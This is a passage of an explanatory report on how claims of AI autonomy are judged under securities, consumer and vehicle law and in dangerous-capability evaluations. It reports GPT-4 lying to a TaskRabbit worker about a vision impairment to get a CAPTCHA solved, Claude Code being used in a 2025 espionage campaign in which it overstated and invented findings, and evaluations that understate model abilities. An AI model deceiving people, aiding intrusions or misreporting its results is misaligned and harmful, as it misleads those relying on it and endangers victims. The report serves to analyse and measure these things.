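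| Not verified | Whether anyone intervened on OpenAI's servers |

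## What the law asks of those who claim autonomy

No general law in the United States requires a company to complete a form like this one or to state how often people step in. Authorities rely mainly on laws against false statements, most of them older than today's AI. Securities law protects a company's investors and consumer law protects its customers, so the same autonomy claim can be lawful under one and unlawful under the other.

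### What the authorities have to prove

A securities case depends on whether a statement was false or misleading, whether it mattered to investors, and what the speaker knew or should have known.

A correct number can still mislead if investors misunderstand what it counts, which was the SEC's objection to Presto's "non-intervention" rate.

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under that part of the rule over silence alone. A start-up may therefore be safe if it never describes how its app places orders, but not if it advertises "fully automated checkout" without mentioning its clerks. A company can also tell half-truths that hide its use of AI. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims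 Over AI Use Omissions* reports a 2026 ruling that let investors pursue claims that CVS Health had concealed how much of its profit came from using AI.

The statement also has to be material. Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information. The difference between intervention rates of 5 and 100 per cent would almost certainly meet that test, though the difference between 1 and 2 per cent might not. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) bases its finding of materiality partly on what professionals said. An analyst would have considered the extent of human involvement material in rating the stock. In December 2022 an asset manager also told Presto that it had to be "front and center" about having only one commercial deployment and no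 patented technology, because investors who discovered this later would be very unlikely to invest.

The hardest thing to prove is usually the speaker's state of mind. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act forbids using a material misstatement to obtain money when offering or selling securities. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC need only show negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, to prove a violation of that section. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Recklessness is far worse than negligence, and generally means that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

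Suppose a founder tells investors that her app completes 95 per cent of orders without human help, and the true figure is zero. If she copied the number from an old slide without checking it, she was probably negligent. If her engineers warned her that the number was wrong and she refused to check, she was arguably reckless. If she had seen the true figure, she knew her claim was false. The investors lost the same amount in each case, but only recklessness or knowledge would support a fraud charge under Rule 10b-5. To convict her of a crime, prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she acted wilfully.

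### Why Presto paid nothing and Nate's founder was indicted

Presto settled under the negligence standard. It agreed to stop violating the law but paid no penalty, and it neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC said it had considered the company's financial condition, its cooperation and its corrections. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months earlier, so a large fine might have come mostly from money left for creditors and the shareholders the false statements had misled.

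The outcome was mild given what the SEC found. Presto's executives had warned one another that the published rates were misleading, evidence that can support a charge of knowing fraud. The SEC gave no reason in its order for choosing the lesser charge. According to the order, Presto had no established process between September 2022 and December 2024 for drafting, reviewing or approving the periodic reports it had to file. Nobody was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings, so an executive could know that a number was misleading without having the job of correcting it.

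Albert Saniger, Nate's founder, faces much more serious allegations. The SEC (2025) alleges that he "knew or recklessly disregarded" that the app did not use AI to complete purchases. He is also criminally charged with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud (Debevoise, *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing*, 2025). Each count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

White & Case, which represented Presto, attributes the contrast between the two cases to prosecutors' growing confidence in bringing cases about AI. That may be part of the reason, but the firm had reason to stress how similar the cases were, and the alleged concealment at Nate went much further. Saniger allegedly restricted the dashboard, gave priority to investors' test purchases and told contractors to remove any mention of Nate from their social media profiles. After The Information's article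 in June 2022, he allegedly told investors that people handled only payment risks, data labelling, training and "edge cases". If prosecutors can prove these acts, they will have strong evidence that he knew the truth would undermine his claims. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

The case has moved slowly. In July 2025, Holland & Knight (2025) described both the civil and criminal proceedings as dormant because the authorities had not yet served Saniger. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reports that the SEC had to serve him in Spain under an international convention, and that in the criminal case he waived extradition and was released on a $250,000 bond. The civil court scheduled its first conference for 26 June 2026. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and a status conference was set for 5 November. News outlets had not widely reported its outcome by early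 December, so the allegations remain untested.

The case of Paul Roberts of Kubient, who went to prison, is of little help in understanding how the law treats autonomy claims. He booked revenue for work that nobody had done, so prosecutors didn't need to persuade a jury about how much of a real task the AI had performed.

Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that in 2026 a federal jury in California found that Japheth Dillman had deceived investors by saying his company's automatic trading platform was up and running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement. The jury had to decide whether the platform was working at all. It would be harder to decide whether a service that used both working software and clerks counted as "automated". Saniger's trial, if there is one, may involve that question, because the SEC says Nate also used bots.

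### Blood tests and a rolling truck

Long before the current AI boom, investors were paying for technology that did not do the advertised work. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million by saying that its own analyser could run a broad range of tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC, the device could run only a limited number, and Theranos tested most samples on modified commercial machines. The hidden help came from other companies' machines, but customers, like users of Nate's app, could not tell from a correct result what had produced it.

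Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, settled with the SEC for $500,000, returned 18.9 million shares and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company. A jury later convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The same jury acquitted her of the charges concerning patients, which shows that proving someone lied to a product's investors does not automatically prove a crime against its users.

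Nikola, which planned to make electric and hydrogen trucks, published a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. The company paid $125 million to settle with the SEC, and a jury convicted its founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while a judge was still considering how much he should repay investors. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year End Update* (2026) reports that later in 2025 the SEC also dropped civil cases against executives, including Devon Archer, who had received clemency after jury convictions. A founder deciding how much to exaggerate may now reasonably think that even a conviction can be undone, though few defendants can count on a pardon.

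Regulators often call such cases AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated statements about the use or abilities of AI in a product. The term covers both false claims to use AI and false claims that the AI works without people. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges of the first kind, that they had advertised AI-driven investment abilities they did not have. Presto did use AI to turn speech into text, but falsely claimed that people weren't taking the orders. An investigator can disprove the first kind of claim by showing that the software doesn't exist, but has to count interventions to disprove the second.

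### Evidence before advertising

US consumer law comes closer to requiring that count. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it at federal level, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Since the 1970s it has also required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the type of claim, the cost of testing it and the harm if it is false.

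Under this rule, a company that advertises "95 per cent of orders completed without human help" must have counted its orders before publishing the number. A founder who had honestly never checked would violate the FTC's rule by failing to check, although she would have a partial defence to a charge of securities fraud.

The FTC applied the rule to DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and employed no lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features. The FTC's order, made final in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a lawyer.

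Unlike the Presto case, the FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned how well the software worked. The agency did not allege that lawyers were secretly writing the documents. Later cases also concerned performance. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC said independent testing had found 53 per cent accuracy on general text. In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which sold software meant to hold telephone conversations and replace human sales staff. It alleged that the company had misled small businesses about what the product could do and how much they could earn with it.

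These cases show that the FTC will ask for evidence when a company states a percentage or claims that its product replaces people. They do not establish what evidence an autonomy claim needs. A test in which 95 per cent of orders arrived correctly would be a reasonable basis for saying that the service works, but not for saying that the software works alone. A regulator that asked only for accuracy tests would therefore be unable to tell whether people were helping.

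The FTC's power to recover money is also limited. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of obtaining refunds directly from a federal court. The agency can still recover money by other routes, but they are slower or apply only to certain violations. A first FTC order matters mainly because it forbids certain conduct and exposes the company to civil penalties if it violates the order.

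### Who may call a car self-driving

Lawmakers have gone further with cars, because a driver who wrongly believes a car can drive itself may stop watching the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. The government may reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and a business commits the first offence if it uses a reserved term for any other vehicle. It commits the second if its marketing, in words or pictures, is likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself. The most serious cases can lead to two years in prison. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve, including "self-driving" and "driverless". It plans to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

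The Act can regulate the word because it defines when a vehicle travels autonomously. A vehicle does so if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A robotaxi would therefore not count as autonomous if someone watched it by video, ready to brake, even if that person never touched the controls. It could still count as autonomous if an assistant only answered queries the car sent while stopped. As with the J3016 standard, a car could therefore meet the British definition and still have a high intervention rate.

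California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since both systems needed a driver's constant attention. Tesla pointed out that it told drivers to stay alert. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had been misleading, and gave Tesla time to change it to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licence. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the other name.

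The human doing part of the work in this case was not hidden, because it was the customer behind the wheel. But California's decision concerns how far small print can correct the impression a product name gives, and that also matters for hidden help. A company that calls its app "fully autonomous" and mentions "human review" on page 30 of its terms of service has technically disclosed its human workers, but it would be unwise to rely on that disclosure. The case also took more than three years to change a product name that thousands of drivers saw every day.

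### False statements about frontier models

California and New York have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

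Autonomy is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident in which a model contributes in certain ways to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These ways include giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

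If a large developer announced that its model couldn't complete a major cyberattack without an expert, but the developer's own tests showed that the model could, the announcement would probably be a false statement about catastrophic risk. The wording could also cover exaggerated autonomy, such as a claim that a model had carried out a dangerous attack alone when an engineer had supplied the decisive step. But this part of the law wouldn't cover false claims that a model had proved a theorem or sorted packages without help, because they aren't about catastrophic risk. Investors or customers would have to rely on the ordinary rules.

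New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The state's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, so damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

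The authorities' burden of proof differs from law to law:

| Law | Who can enforce it | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, Section 17(a)(2) | SEC | Negligence is enough |
| Rule 10b-5, civil case | SEC or investors | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Rule 10b-5, criminal case | Federal prosecutors | Wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt |
| FTC Act, deceptive practices | FTC | None needed |
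| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | None needed, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt |

An attorney general still has to find out that a statement was false, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could examine records before an accident or a whistleblower gave anyone a reason to. How much this helps with an autonomy claim will depend on what auditors examine. An auditor who checks that a developer ran the tests its framework promised may never notice that a tester gave the model a hint, unless the audit also covers the full logs.

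### What enforcement achieves

Most of these cases came too late to protect the people who had paid. Nate's investors put in money between 2019 and 2022, The Information questioned the company's AI in June 2022, and the charges followed almost three years later, after Nate had collapsed. The Wall Street Journal exposed Theranos in 2015, and the SEC charged it in 2018. A short-selling firm, which profits when a share price falls, published the story of Nikola's rolling truck ten months before the SEC charged Milton. Regulators take longer because they have to prove what outsiders can publish as a suspicion, so an investor can't treat the absence of charges as evidence that a claim is true.

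An investigation can help investors before it ends. Presto corrected its figures 13 months before the SEC's formal order, after learning that the agency was looking into them, so anyone who bought shares in between had access to the correct numbers.

WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down 40 per cent from 583 two years earlier. The agency returned $731 million to harmed investors, nearly three times as much as the year before, and its leaders say they do not measure success by case counts. David Woodcock, the director of enforcement, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Fewer cases could still deter false claims if the SEC chose them well,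 but the penalties in some of the early AI cases were small. A firm that expected a one-in-ten chance of paying what Delphia paid would face an average penalty of $22,500, much less than it could hope to gain from a convincing story about AI. The calculation is different for an individual founder, who could go to prison.

Investors can also sue. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023. But investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 normally can't demand the company's internal documents until they have set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness. If the company made a false autonomy claim, those facts are likely to be in logs and messages the investors can't yet see. In 2026 a judge dismissed a suit against an automation company because the investors had not shown that the defendants intentionally inflated its share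 price (Law360, *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good*). That suit concerned a sales strategy, but investors misled about how often humans intervene would face the same obstacle.

When companies such as Presto settle without admitting or contesting the findings, no court has to decide how much human help makes "automated" misleading. Quinn Emanuel argue that this leaves the outer limits of liability poorly defined, and that Saniger's case could be the first to test them. But a verdict might not answer the question for companies with moderate intervention rates, because if the jury accepts that Nate's automation rate was essentially zero, it won't have to decide whether 60 per cent would have been enough.

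There is still a good case that existing law is sufficient. Quinn Emanuel points out that the SEC is applying familiar legal theories to a new kind of company, and those theories worked against Theranos without a statute specific to blood analysers. A law written specifically for AI would need to define human help, and companies would soon learn to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. A new offence also would not have changed the outcomes that look weakest, because Milton was pardoned after his conviction and Presto had little money to pay with.

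This argument is persuasive about lies, since someone who says that no people are involved while managing a call centre full of them is already breaking the law if investors rely on the claim. It is less persuasive about vagueness. Fraud law discourages a company from publishing a precise false number, but the easiest way to comply is to publish no number at all. Robotaxi companies that refuse to say how often their remote staff help are not defrauding anyone by refusing, yet the public still can't check how autonomous the cars are. A narrow duty to count interventions would address this better than a new fraud offence. A regulator could require any company that advertises a service as autonomous to record interventions and state who is included in the count.

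A buyer can create a similar duty by contract without waiting for legislation. The seller promises that people will intervene in no more than, say, 5 per cent of orders, defines "people" to include its suppliers' staff, and lets the buyer's auditor check a sample of orders every quarter. If the rate is 40 per cent, the buyer usually has to prove only that the seller broke the promise, not that anyone intended to deceive. The contract can also fix the refund in advance, so the buyer doesn't have to argue about what the missing automation was worth.

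## Autonomy claims in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into many companies' computers at once. A company that sells automation gains if its system looks more independent than it is. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities may instead prefer a low score, because it may have to strengthen security and delay release if the score is high. So an evaluator has to look for both human help that raised the score and half-hearted testing that lowered it.

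### Thresholds for helping people and for acting alone

The largest developers publish safety policies that set capability thresholds, meaning abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes these as things a system might "help someone do" or might be able to "do on its own". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains both kinds:

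| Developer | A threshold for helping people | A threshold for acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | The model can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention" |

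Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Its Critical Capability Levels for misuse depend on "uplift", the amount a model adds to what an attacker could already do. Those for machine-learning research depend on how far a model speeds up or automates AI researchers' work. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves Critical Capability Levels for "critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies", and in April 2026 it added a separate set of Tracked Capability Levels in some fields.

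Some thresholds cover both helping people and doing their work for them. OpenAI's highest biological threshold, Critical, applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with suitable equipment and no human intervention. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon assumes that a well-funded team is present throughout. A model crosses it by replacing one team member, a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world have.

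There are also two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One is for a model to replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is for the company to find that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Thousands of people could still be directing the work in this second case. In Anthropic's example, effective computing normally grows ninefold in a given period, so doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold, as much as in two normal periods.

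On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic attributes the decision to its general pace of progress and the abilities it expects later models to have, not to anything it had seen current models do. In the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company judged, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The filing was therefore not an announcement that Claude can do research alone.

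OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends on autonomy. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, explaining that with the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step".

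That explanation is looser than the threshold. A model that needs a person's help at one step in ten works without a person guiding each step, but still needs human intervention. OpenAI may have been paraphrasing for a general audience, and treating a borderline model as Critical is the cautious choice. But an autonomy claim could depend largely on which of the two phrases is used. OpenAI could define "intervention" when it revises the framework, which it promised to do in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), two weeks before it confirmed Astra's rating.

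EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also has a Critical rating for cybersecurity and a High rating for AI self-improvement. To get the High rating, a model must help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

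### Two opposite mistakes

An evaluator can credit a model with work that the evaluator did. For example, one of the few hundred specialists in the field might use a harmless stand-in task to test a model against Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon. The model gets stuck, the specialist takes five seconds to suggest that it recheck its third assumption, and the model then finishes. The test was supposed to find out whether a team could manage without such a specialist, but it has shown only that the model can use a specialist's advice.

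The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real ability because a person was present. OpenAI's threshold for novices assumes that a person is involved, so human help is no reason to dismiss a result under that threshold. Even when a threshold is about acting alone, the help may be trivial. Feng and colleagues' example of an agent that needs a user to approve one action applies here too, because a criminal can give that approval by clicking a button.

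Whether human help invalidates a result depends on whether real users could have the same help outside the laboratory. A hint from a virologist invalidates a test of what novices can do with a model. But if a novice rephrases a question three times, the evaluator should still count the result, because real novices do that too.

A test of how much a model helps people also needs a comparison group that works without it. OpenAI uses "counterfactual" to mean compared with what the same people could do with the tools of 2021. If 20 per cent of novices completed a stand-in task with those tools and 50 per cent did so with the model, the model would have added 30 percentage points. A model could add that much even if it failed every attempt at the task without human help.

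Poor testing can hide an ability as effectively as a strict rule against help. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

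Overestimating a model's abilities may delay a useful product, but dismissing a real ability may do more harm by putting a dangerous product on sale without safeguards. This is a good reason to act cautiously on an uncertain result, but not to record the evaluator's work as the model's, since the next evaluator will need an accurate starting point to tell whether models are improving.

### The TaskRabbit test

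The best-known story of an AI deceiving a person comes from one of these evaluations. In March 2023, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the independent group METR, test early versions of the model for the ability to acquire resources and copy themselves. In one test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle websites use to block software, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs.

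The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution. News outlets and social media soon turned this into a story about an AI that had decided to hire a human and lied to get its way.

The evaluators gave a fuller account in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the details in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023). The researchers had done much more than watch:

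| The researchers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Set the goal and described the tools it could use | Worked out replies and next steps in text |
| Suggested using TaskRabbit | Wrote the request to the worker |
| Operated the website, since the model could not use a browser itself | Recognised that admitting to being a robot could spoil the plan |
| Asked it to reason out loud | Invented the vision impairment |

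Mitchell's objection is sound. A researcher came up with the idea of paying a person to get past a barrier meant for machines. The most alarming part of the popular version is the claim that the model thought of it. By this report's definition, the intervention rate for the task was 100 per cent.

But the model came up with the lie itself, and the lie suited the situation well. An evaluator who discarded the whole episode because people had operated the website would have missed early evidence that a language model could deceive someone in pursuit of a goal. Operating the browser was also the easiest of these human contributions to automate, and within two years developers were selling agents that operated websites by themselves.

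The TaskRabbit worker provided a different kind of human help. A model that finds, pays and instructs a worker has obtained that help through its own actions. OpenAI's framework allows for this in its "long-range autonomy" category, which covers a model that can carry out a long series of harmful actions "without being directed by a human", including by manipulating people when necessary. Evaluators should log the two kinds of help separately, because only help from the evaluators makes the model look more independent than it is.

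Because this was a single episode, neither the lie nor the hints show how often GPT-4 would have succeeded. The evaluators' overall finding attracted much less attention than the anecdote. They judged the early versions they tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own, though they had not been able to train those versions further for these tasks.

### What one correction is worth

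People tend to judge help by its quantity, so a single hint in a long run sounds negligible. The arithmetic of long tasks makes it anything but. Take a task with ten steps, in which the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing unaided is:

> 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now let a person repair one failed step per run, after which the model carries on. The run succeeds if the model makes no mistakes or exactly one:

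> 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.35 + 0.39 = 0.74

One repair raises the success rate from 35 to 74 per cent, and a second would raise it to 93 per cent. With one repair available, more than half of the successful runs (39 of every 74) would have failed without it. The model completed nine of the ten steps in each of those runs, so its developer could truthfully say that the AI did 90 per cent of the work.

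The same announcement would fit very different models:

| What happens in a ten-step task | AI's share when a person acts | Success without the person |
|---|---|---|
| The model does nine steps perfectly and can never do the tenth | 90% | 0% |
| The model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a person repairs one failure | 90% | 35% |
| The model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, but company rules reserve one step for a person | 90% | 99% |

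The percentage of the work done by an AI system shows only how people and software divided a job on one occasion. Finding out what would have happened without the people requires running the task again without them.

Real steps aren't independent. A model that has misunderstood the task will probably get several steps wrong for the same reason. One repair may then do less than the formula predicts, or far more if it clears up the misunderstanding. Models can also notice and correct their own mistakes. If the model would have caught half of its failed steps a few minutes later, its unaided success rate would be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), and a helper who fixed each failure at once would get credit for steps the model would have fixed itself. The calculation also treats all steps as equally hard, but in a real project the person usually steps in where the model is weakest and help makes the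 most difference.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each operation.

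Those two figures can't both measure the same thing. If the decision points made up the 10 to 20 per cent of the work done by people, a whole operation would consist of only 20 to 60 units of work, which is implausibly few for an intrusion that Anthropic said involved thousands of requests. The percentage probably refers to routine technical work, and the decision points to moments when a person had to authorise the next stage. Both estimates could be right, but a reader can't combine them into an intervention rate, and neither measures how often the AI succeeded unaided.

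How people intervene matters more than how often they do. Suppose an operation has five stages, and the AI completes each one correctly 60 per cent of the time. With no human checks, the operation succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If a person checks each result, catches any failure and has the AI retry that stage once, each stage succeeds 84 per cent of the time and the operation 42 per cent. If the person only clicks "continue" after each stage, the rate stays at 8 per cent, although the log would show a handful of brief human decisions in both cases.

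According to Anthropic's report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work. Somebody had to verify its results, and the company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It isn't clear whether the four to six decision points include that verification.

Outside experts were sceptical for other reasons. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Goodin of Ars Technica quoted Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who refused to believe that attackers could get more cooperation from these models than anyone else could. Others compared the AI to hacking software that had existed for years, or complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders.

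Tentler's objection is weaker than the one about missing traces, because a well-funded group can try many approaches and discard the failures, while an ordinary user remembers every refusal. Without the traces, outsiders couldn't compare Anthropic's account with what had happened on the victims' computers. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person to have typed each request, but, as with the comments on Moltbook, a person could still have decided what the requests were for.

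Models have improved greatly since then, and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra makes a largely autonomous attack much easier to believe in 2026. It is no evidence of who did what in 2025. For that, an investigator would need:

- a definition of the unit behind "80 to 90 per cent", whether commands, hours or stages
- the time and text of every message from the human operators
- the number of times they rejected, corrected or repeated the AI's work
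- the results for all 30 or so targets, including the failures
- records from the victims' systems, to identify actions that did not come from Claude

Anthropic had the messages and replies that passed through its servers, so it could have given most of this to a government institute or another trusted investigator without publishing anything useful to an attacker. The records from the victims' systems are needed because the operators could also have worked outside Claude.

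An investigator with the logs could repeat parts of the campaign against harmless copies of the targets, replacing the operators' decisions with an automatic "continue". The drop in the success rate would measure how much those decisions had contributed.

The campaign would still matter if the AI's share turned out to have been 50 per cent, because the group didn't need an autonomous attacker. A better measure of the threat would be how many hours skilled people spent on each target, compared with similar campaigns before they had the AI. If five people did what used to take fifty, the model helped them a great deal, whatever proportion of the commands it ran.

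### Who checks autonomy claims in late 2026

The most widely quoted measure of what models can do alone is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then gives the tasks to a model, with tools but without a human helper, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. Task length here means the time people need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes.

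In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A small amount of hidden help would distort this figure badly. If failures occur at a steady average rate as a task gets longer, and a task of a certain length produces *m* failures on average, then:

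> chance of success unaided = e⁻ᵐ
>
> chance of success with one repair = e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m)

The first equals 50 per cent when *m* is 0.69, and the second when *m* is 1.68, 2.4 times as high. One repair per task would therefore extend a 27-hour horizon to about 65 hours, which equals about four and a half months of progress at METR's rate of doubling.

METR is in a good position to exclude hidden human help because it chooses the tasks, runs them and keeps the records. However, requests to a commercial model go to the developer's servers, where METR can't see whether people intervene. First Proof's organisers faced the same gap. It seems unlikely that a developer would station experts there to repair METR's runs, and they would struggle to keep up with current models. The choice of tasks is a greater limitation. A model can find its mistakes when it can test its code against a checkable answer,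 but in much real work only a person can tell that something has gone wrong.

METR has also examined work inside a developer. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

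In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. This finding concerns researchers and models working together, so it would hold even if a person had intervened in every task.

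Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. An investor can arrange a similar confidential inspection, with a list of what the inspector may not reveal. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, but not on Anthropic's alone.

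OpenAI publishes the figure closest to an unaided success rate for real work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

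These numbers are much more useful than an advertised level of autonomy because they come with a type of task, a length and a date, and they include the failures. But the staff choose which tasks to hand over, and that choice can change the average even if the agents don't improve. At the October rates for those two kinds of work, a researcher who assigned only serving code would get a success rate of 25 per cent. If the same researcher made monitoring 40 per cent of the assignments, the rate would rise to about 47 per cent. OpenAI's agents almost certainly improved between March and October, as METR's independent tests would suggest, but it is harder to say how much of the doubling came from better agents without the rate for each kind of task in both months.

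The evidence behind the three sets of figures is open to different people:

| Figure | Who ran the work | Who could examine the records |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | METR | METR, except for what happens on developers' servers |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR for the data it received; the public has a redacted account |
| OpenAI's 46 per cent | OpenAI | OpenAI |

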